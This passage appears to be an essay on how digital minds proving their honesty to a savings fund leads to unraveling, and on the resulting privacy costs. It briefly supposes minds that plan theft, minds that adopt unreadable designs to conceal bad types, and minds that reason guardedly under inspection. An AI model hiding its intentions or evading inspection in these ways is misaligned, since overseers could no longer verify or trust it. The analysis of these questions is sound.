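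If a subsidy raises the share of minds that can give a proof from 90 to 99 percent, the average terms of the newly able minds rise from 0.24 to 0.50. But the remaining 1 percent, perhaps minds with unreadable designs, fall from 0.24 to 0.09. The subsidy also exposes minds that had been hiding, so a mind of type 0.1 that used to get 0.24 now gets 0.10. A government that pays for proofs therefore harms the minds it can't help, and would have to protect them some other way.

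### Proving that one is unable

A mind might instead prove that it has no proof to give. An independent laboratory could certify that nobody can read a particular design, or a hosting company could confirm that it refused an inspection the mind had asked for. Like a certificate that a test found no answer, such a proof would earn terms of 0.5 only if other minds couldn't qualify by deliberately making themselves unable to prove anything about themselves.

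Suppose nine minds in ten can give a proof at first, and any of them can switch to an unreadable design without loss. Those with poor results would switch and use the certificate to conceal them, as they had used silence. The certificate's value would fall to 0.24, which is what silence was worth before. If switching lowered a mind's payoff by 0.2, the certificate would be worth 0.29. It reaches 0.5 only if switching lowers the payoff by at least 0.5.

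A certificate that a mind can't produce a proof protects that mind better the harder the inability is to acquire. Humans are in a strong position because no other mind can become human to avoid an inspection. A certificate for an unreadable design would be more believable if the maker had fixed the design before anyone knew how to read other minds. Minds that don't know their own motives are in the weakest position, because they couldn't easily prove their ignorance, and neither could a court, as Peppet notes of ignorance in general.

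### Track records, trials and bonds

People who can't prove what they will do can sometimes rely on a track record instead. Pallais (2014), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, tested how much this helps. She hired 952 randomly chosen workers in an online marketplace and gave each a public evaluation, detailed for some and coarse for others. Being hired substantially improved workers' later employment, and detailed evaluations helped more than coarse ones. Under plausible assumptions, the benefits to the market exceeded the cost of the experiment, which suggests that some of these workers should already have been hired.

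Pallais's explanation also shows why funds may not offer trials to unproven minds. If the evaluation is public, other employers can bid for the worker without having paid to find out that she was good. The first employer pays for the whole trial but gets only part of the benefit, so employers try out too few newcomers. Workers and employers both lose, and no single employer has enough reason to fix it. A group of savings funds could share the cost of trials, or a public body could pay for them.

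The comparison with digital minds is imperfect, because a worker who is bad at a task soon shows it, while a disloyal mind may wait years for a good chance to steal. A trial with small sums limits the fund's losses but reveals little about what the mind would do with large ones. A record also belongs to a particular version of a mind, so a maker that updates the mind may have to start the record again. And a detailed record of conduct discloses information about the mind, so a mind that values its privacy may have to give some of it up to make up for the proof it lacks.

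A bond works better against patient thieves, because the mind forfeits it no matter when the theft happens. But a bond has to be worth about $1 million to deter a theft of that size. At an interest rate of 5 percent, tying up that money costs an honest mind $50,000 a year, and a mind that couldn't afford a proof can't afford this. An insurer could post the bond, but if it couldn't tell honest minds from dishonest ones either, it would charge them all the same premium, and honest minds would again pay for the dishonest ones.

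A mind with no assets can still accept conditions. Peppet cites a study of early college applications by the economist Sam-Ho Lee, who argued that admissions officers, unable to observe how good applicants are, accept more of those who apply early because applying early shows enthusiasm. A mind might similarly volunteer for closer supervision, such as human approval of every large payment. This would burden dishonest minds more than honest ones, though the fund would have to pay the supervisors.

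### A duty to offer another route

A law could require receivers to give anyone without a proof some other way to qualify. Muralidharan and his coauthors reached a similar conclusion after more than a decade of research on biometric identification in Indian welfare programmes. In later policy suggestions, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar put safeguards against exclusion first, including a way to collect benefits when the electronic check fails. They also advised officials to put improving things for recipients ahead of saving money. A fallback that is easy to use may let some of the old corruption back in, so its designers have to weigh that risk against the risk of excluding eligible people.

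The National Research Council proposed something similar for lie detectors. If agencies use polygraphs for screening at all, it advised, a failed test should only trigger a detailed investigation and never decide a person's job. Doctors can use imperfect screening tests, it added, because they often have a more accurate test to follow up with. It said no such test existed for the polygraph, and a fund that can't read a mind may not have one either.

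Where a second check exists, it may not be very expensive. The border agency's background investigations cost an average of $3,200. In the example of 100 applicants, investigating all 65 who failed the polygraph would cost $208,000 and clear at least 43 of them, or about $4,800 for each additional recruit. But the agency wanted more polygraphs because they would reduce the number of failed investigations, so investigating people who failed the polygraph would give up part of that saving.

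The savings fund has less reason to offer silent applicants a second check as proof spreads. A perfect check would eliminate the fund's expected loss on a silent applicant, which is 0.081 when half of all minds can give a proof, 0.061 at 90 percent and 0.028 at 99 percent. The loss shrinks because the silent group comes to consist mostly of minds that really are bad. Over the same range, the average penalty on a mind with no proof rises from 0.09 to 0.41. Funds might therefore offer a second check voluntarily in the early years and drop it later, when the few minds that still needed it would lose the most without it.

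## Is disclosure forced by inference a loss of privacy?

A mind that can't produce a proof is disadvantaged through no choice of its own. The wrong is harder to identify when a mind gives a proof because staying silent would leave it too badly off. The mind agreed, the proof revealed a single fact, and the fund offered terms that matched that fact. Some writers think such a mind has lost nothing it was entitled to keep. Others think the pressure to disclose is itself an invasion of privacy.

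### The case for openness

Posner argues in *An Economic Theory of Privacy* (1978) that people "sell" themselves as well as goods, and that we think it wrong for a seller to describe his goods falsely or incompletely. People, he says, profess high standards so that others will deal with them, and hide the facts that would show their real character. His examples include a worker who conceals a serious illness from his employer and a man who doesn't tell his fiancée that he is sterile. In a passage that Econlib (2005) quotes, he calls such concealment "a species of fraud".

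Posner rejects a general legal duty to confess one's faults as impractical, but he wants others to be free to discover them. By that standard, unraveling works very well because the facts emerge without any prying.

He would protect a secret if forced disclosure would discourage people from producing something useful. A trade secret qualifies, and so does a shrewd bargainer's opinion of what something is worth, because forming it took effort. The hidden defects of a house don't qualify, because the owner learns of them just by living there. A mind's plan to steal is more like a defect in a house, since the mind didn't have to work to discover it. The maker's training method may well be a trade secret, but a zero-knowledge proof could reveal the plan without revealing the method.

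Openness also helps good types whom others have grouped with bad ones. In *Privacy versus Antidiscrimination*, Strahilevitz (2008) describes how people who lack facts about individuals judge them by their group. Some waiters, for example, expect black customers to tip badly and may serve them less attentively, which can make the expectation come true. He writes that, in the standard account, this kind of guessing explains more of the discrimination than racial hostility does. A proof would similarly keep a trustworthy mind from being judged by its maker's poor reputation.

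Peppet accepts part of this case. He cites an estimate that a quarter of American credit reports contain serious errors, which people could correct by handing over verified records. They would then at least be sorted by accurate information, which he considers fairer, if not more just. He also quotes a driver who said that having an insurer's monitor in his car kept him on his best behaviour.

The fund's clients have savings at risk, and full disclosure protects them by letting the fund match its terms to each mind. If machines have no privacy to lose, as some people believe, nothing outweighs the clients' gain.

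### Where the comparison with fraud fails

A mind that stays silent doesn't deceive a fund that knows which types stay silent. The clients may still be worse off because information is missing.

Posner also makes an exception for harmless reticence. Most people dislike being seen naked even when they have nothing discreditable to hide, and he thinks the law should respect this reticence because it doesn't harm others. But he doubts that many people generally want to conceal harmless facts, since some will happily tell a stranger on an aeroplane all about themselves.

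A mind of type 0.9 that refuses every proof on principle has this kind of reticence. Its silence makes worse minds harder to detect, but if such refusers are rare, the fund would lose little by tolerating them. Their rarity would also lead the fund to assume that a silent mind is bad.

Posner's other exception is for private conversation. Suppose Ann wants to complain to Ben about Carl. If Carl had a right to listen, Ann would choose her words with him in mind. If everyone had that right, people would speak more formally, and eavesdroppers would soon learn very little. A mind that expected others to read its reasoning would have the same incentive to reason guardedly, which might make it worse at its job and harder to understand.

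This practical argument for keeping a mind's reasoning private doesn't depend on the mind's dignity. It is weaker against a proof of the mind's type, because a mind that becomes lastingly honest to pass a test of honesty has done what the fund wanted.

### Consent under pressure

Peppet thinks privacy law defines harm too narrowly because it assumes that voluntary disclosure causes none. Many proposed reforms would make consent better informed, for example by requiring companies to explain what data they collect and how they will use it. But people who understand all this perfectly may still disclose to avoid what others would infer from their silence. Giving people control that is too risky to use would be, in his words, "a meaningless victory".

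Peppet's best example is a student whose rival volunteered her own plans to employers, telling them she didn't want children soon. The student felt invaded, though nobody had asked her anything. Peppet admits that the exact harm is hard to state. Critics might also reply that a bad driver has no right to hide his record and let careful drivers subsidize him.

That reply works better for bad drivers than for the student. Wanting children isn't a fault, and she wasn't taking anything from her rival that she ought to give back. Whether the pressure to disclose wrongs somebody seems to depend on whether the receiver has a good claim to the fact. The fund's clients have a strong claim to know whether a mind plans to rob them, but only a weak claim to know what it thinks of its maker, even if minds with flattering opinions would gladly prove they hold them.

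Unraveling can happen regardless of this difference. It can reveal any fact that someone can prove and a receiver cares about, however improper the receiver's interest. Peppet asks how suspicious you would look if your spouse suggested that you track each other's location by phone and you refused. A faithful spouse can have good reasons to refuse, but may struggle to explain them without sounding guilty.

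Richards and Hartzog (2017), in *Privacy's Trust Gap*, argue that talk of individual choice hides an imbalance of power between people and the institutions that monitor them. They would require whoever holds the information to be honest about what they do with it, use it discreetly, protect it from outsiders, and be loyal to the people it describes. This partly answers the claim that openness builds trust, because a proof gives the fund a reason to trust the mind but gives the mind no reason to trust the fund. A duty of loyalty could stop the fund from paying a mind less because it had proved that it would never leave. But the duty wouldn't stop unraveling, and might speed it up by making disclosure safer.

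### Redistribution and lost insurance

Peppet quotes Stigler's remark, from *An Introduction to Privacy in Economics and Politics* (1980), that bans on using information redistribute within a class. Sorting people by their information redistributes in the opposite direction, so anyone who counts the good minds' relief as a benefit of openness also has to count the other minds' losses.

One example of such a trade is the American law that requires credit agencies to delete bankruptcies after some years. According to the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI), the deletion transfers money from borrowers who never went bankrupt to those who did. It also lowers total welfare, because prices no longer reflect each borrower's risk. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Data and Welfare in Credit Markets* (2022), a summary of the same research, reports that the affected borrowers gain substantially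 while the loss to society is small.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one borrower in ten has been bankrupt and saves $360 when the record disappears, while the other nine each pay $40 more. Someone who cares most about people in difficulty could reasonably accept that. The argument is weaker for the savings fund, because a lender can profit from risky borrowers by charging them more, but the fund would lose by employing a thief on any terms.

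Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, showed that a fact can be worth a great deal to one person and nothing to the group as a whole. In his example, each person has 100 units of corn now and will have 200 next year if the harvest is good or 80 if it is bad. People can trade claims to next year's corn. A claim to one unit costs 0.3 units of today's corn if it pays only after a good harvest, and 0.5 if it pays only after a bad one.

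Someone who alone learns that the harvest will be good can sell, for 40, his claims to the 80 units he would get in a bad harvest, use the proceeds to buy 133 more units of the good harvest, and end up with 333 units instead of 200. If everybody learns it, nobody will buy those claims, and each person gets the 200 units he would have had anyway. Hirshleifer concluded that such a community shouldn't pay anything for the forecast.

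The result changes when people can act on the information. In Hirshleifer's example, each person can give up one unit of corn now for about 2.5 more next year, but must choose whether to receive it in a good harvest or a bad one. Without a forecast, everybody invests for the bad harvest, when corn will be scarce. If they all know that the harvest will be good, they can invest for that instead, and the community is better off. The savings fund can also act on what it learns, by entrusting more money to better minds, so proofs have some social value. They would have none if the fund only used them to divide a fixed reward among applicants.

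Early information can even do harm by preventing people from insuring against a loss, which economists call the Hirshleifer effect. Suppose ten neighbours know that one of their houses will burn down, at a loss of $100,000. As long as nobody knows which one, they can each put in $10,000 to cover the loss. But if they learn from a reliable forecast which house it will be before they agree to this, the other nine owners have no reason to contribute.

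Pooling provides similar insurance against having a bad type. A maker about to train a mind doesn't know how it will turn out. If minds can't prove anything, the maker can count on terms of 0.5, but if they can, it faces a gamble with the same average and outcomes from 0 to 1. A maker that values terms by their square root would be as happy with a guaranteed 0.44 as with that gamble.

Several makers could protect themselves by agreeing to share what their minds earn, then having the minds tested. The fund would learn each mind's type, and no maker would bear the whole loss from a bad result. But the makers must agree before anyone knows the results, or those with good minds will refuse to join. Sharing earnings also weakens each maker's reason to train its minds well.

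Information can also help people prepare for trouble. *The Two Faces of Information* models public information that helps people protect themselves but weakens the insurance they can get from one another. When that insurance is the better protection, society is better off without the information, even if it is free and accurate. A mind that learned of a dangerous tendency could seek retraining, so an early test might still be worth having if the mind could see the result before the fund did.

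### Control over access and freedom of thought

Many people think that control over access to one's thoughts matters in itself, whereas the arguments so far have mostly treated privacy as a means to something else. A speaker in a talk published by the University of Oxford cites the historian J. B. Bury's point that people can think whatever they like as long as they conceal it. The speaker distinguishes neural privacy, which protects recordings of the brain, from mental privacy, which protects information about thoughts and emotions whatever its source. An inference from silence uses no brain recording, so it can affect mental privacy without affecting neural privacy.

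*Formalizing Mental Privacy in LogiKEy* (Pasetto, Benzmüller and Markovich, 2026) describes two legal foundations for mental privacy: the general right to privacy, which other interests can outweigh, and freedom of thought, which protects people from being coerced into revealing or adopting beliefs. Lawyers often call freedom of thought absolute, but in practice it may protect only certain kinds of belief.

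Neither a right to privacy nor freedom of thought clearly protects a mind that wants to stay silent. Under a right to privacy, the safety of the fund's clients could outweigh that wish. Freedom of thought would rule out such balancing, but only if the pressure to disclose counts as coercion, and that freedom may not protect a plan to steal.

Pasetto and colleagues also write the right to mental privacy as a formula, in which whoever has the duty must ensure that a person can prevent others from knowing what she believes. If we apply this to intentions after the savings fund's pool has unraveled, a mind of type 0.9 can still prevent the fund from knowing its type by staying silent, because the fund then wrongly takes it to be type 0. A mind of type 0 can't, because the fund rates it correctly whether it speaks or not.

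On this definition, only the very worst mind has lost its privacy. That seems too lenient, because the definition depends only on whether a mind can keep its secret, not on what it loses by doing so. A mind that had to give up every job to keep its secret would still have full privacy.

Their case study shows how a harm can escape this sort of test. An imaginary platform called Cerebra reads brain signals and is forbidden to force its user, Alice, to believe that climate change is acceptable. It learns that she thinks this year is warmer than last, and that she would accept climate change if she also thought last year was too cold. Cerebra steers her into thinking last year was too cold, and she then concludes for herself that climate change is acceptable, so a check for direct coercion on that belief finds nothing.

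Unraveling also changes what someone does without forcing the final step. But Cerebra manipulates Alice using access to her mind, whereas the minds that start the unraveling only reveal facts about themselves. If they wrong the others at all, they do so the way the student's rival did, by using a freedom that most people think the rival should have.

### Whether the claim depends on moral status

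A being has moral status if its interests matter for their own sake. Nobody has settled whether any digital mind has moral status, but even if none does, an unrestricted inspection could expose a client's secrets or make the mind reason worse. These are good reasons to require narrow proofs.

They do much less to support a right to refuse without penalty, because that right would mainly benefit the mind. If the mind has no interests, worse terms for silence hurt only its owner, who is in the same position as the seller of a sealed crate of oranges. Showing that the mind has moral status wouldn't end the argument, since Posner's case against concealment is about human beings, who have moral status too.

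While the question is open, we can compare the harm each protection might spare the mind with the burden it places on other people. Suppose unlimited inspection would harm a mind by 50 units if it has moral status, and insisting on narrow proofs burdens others by 1 unit in extra computing. The protection is worth having if there is more than a 2 percent chance that the mind's interests count. If guaranteeing good terms to silent minds spares the mind the same harm but loses the fund's clients 40 units, the chance must exceed 80 percent. The numbers are invented, but narrow proofs are probably easier to justify, because good terms for silent minds put at risk the savings of people whose moral status nobody doubts.

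An independent judge should estimate that chance, because a fund that wants to inspect minds gains from a low estimate and a maker with something to hide gains from a high one.

### Consent, scope and the freedom to refuse

Unraveling directly breaks only one part of opt-in mental privacy, the promise that nobody is worse off for refusing to disclose. Cost, doubt or naive funds can reduce the penalty for silence, but they seldom remove it while the better minds have reason to disclose. Even a reduced penalty breaks the promise, though a mind facing one may still have a real choice.

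Nobody reads a mind without its agreement, so consent survives at least formally. Whether it means much depends on what the mind would lose by refusing. Suppose a mind needs terms of at least 0.3 to pay for the computer it runs on. If half of all minds can give a proof, a silent mind gets 0.41, so it can refuse and keep running. If nine in ten can, a silent mind gets 0.24, and refusing means shutting down. The law may treat agreement the same way in both cases, even though refusing is a workable option only in the first.

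The penalty for declining is smaller when the test is weak. If a mind's terms equal the chance that it is honest, a mind that passes the lie detector at its stricter threshold gets 0.984. A mind that declines gets about 0.98 if honest and dishonest minds are equally likely to decline. Very few minds would feel forced to take a test for a gain of 0.004. One fund's suspicion also does little harm if nine other employers never ask.

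The promise of narrow scope holds up best, and it is most valuable when refusing has serious consequences, because a mind that has to prove its honesty can still keep everything else to itself. But narrow scope limits only what each proof reveals, not how many proofs a receiver can expect. Twenty yes-or-no facts are enough to single out one mind in a million if each splits the population in half independently of the others. If refusing to prove any of them counts against the mind, it can end up almost fully described by proofs that each reveal one fact. Narrow scope therefore protects a mind under pressure only if something also limits the questions, such as a rule that the fund may consider honesty and nothing else.
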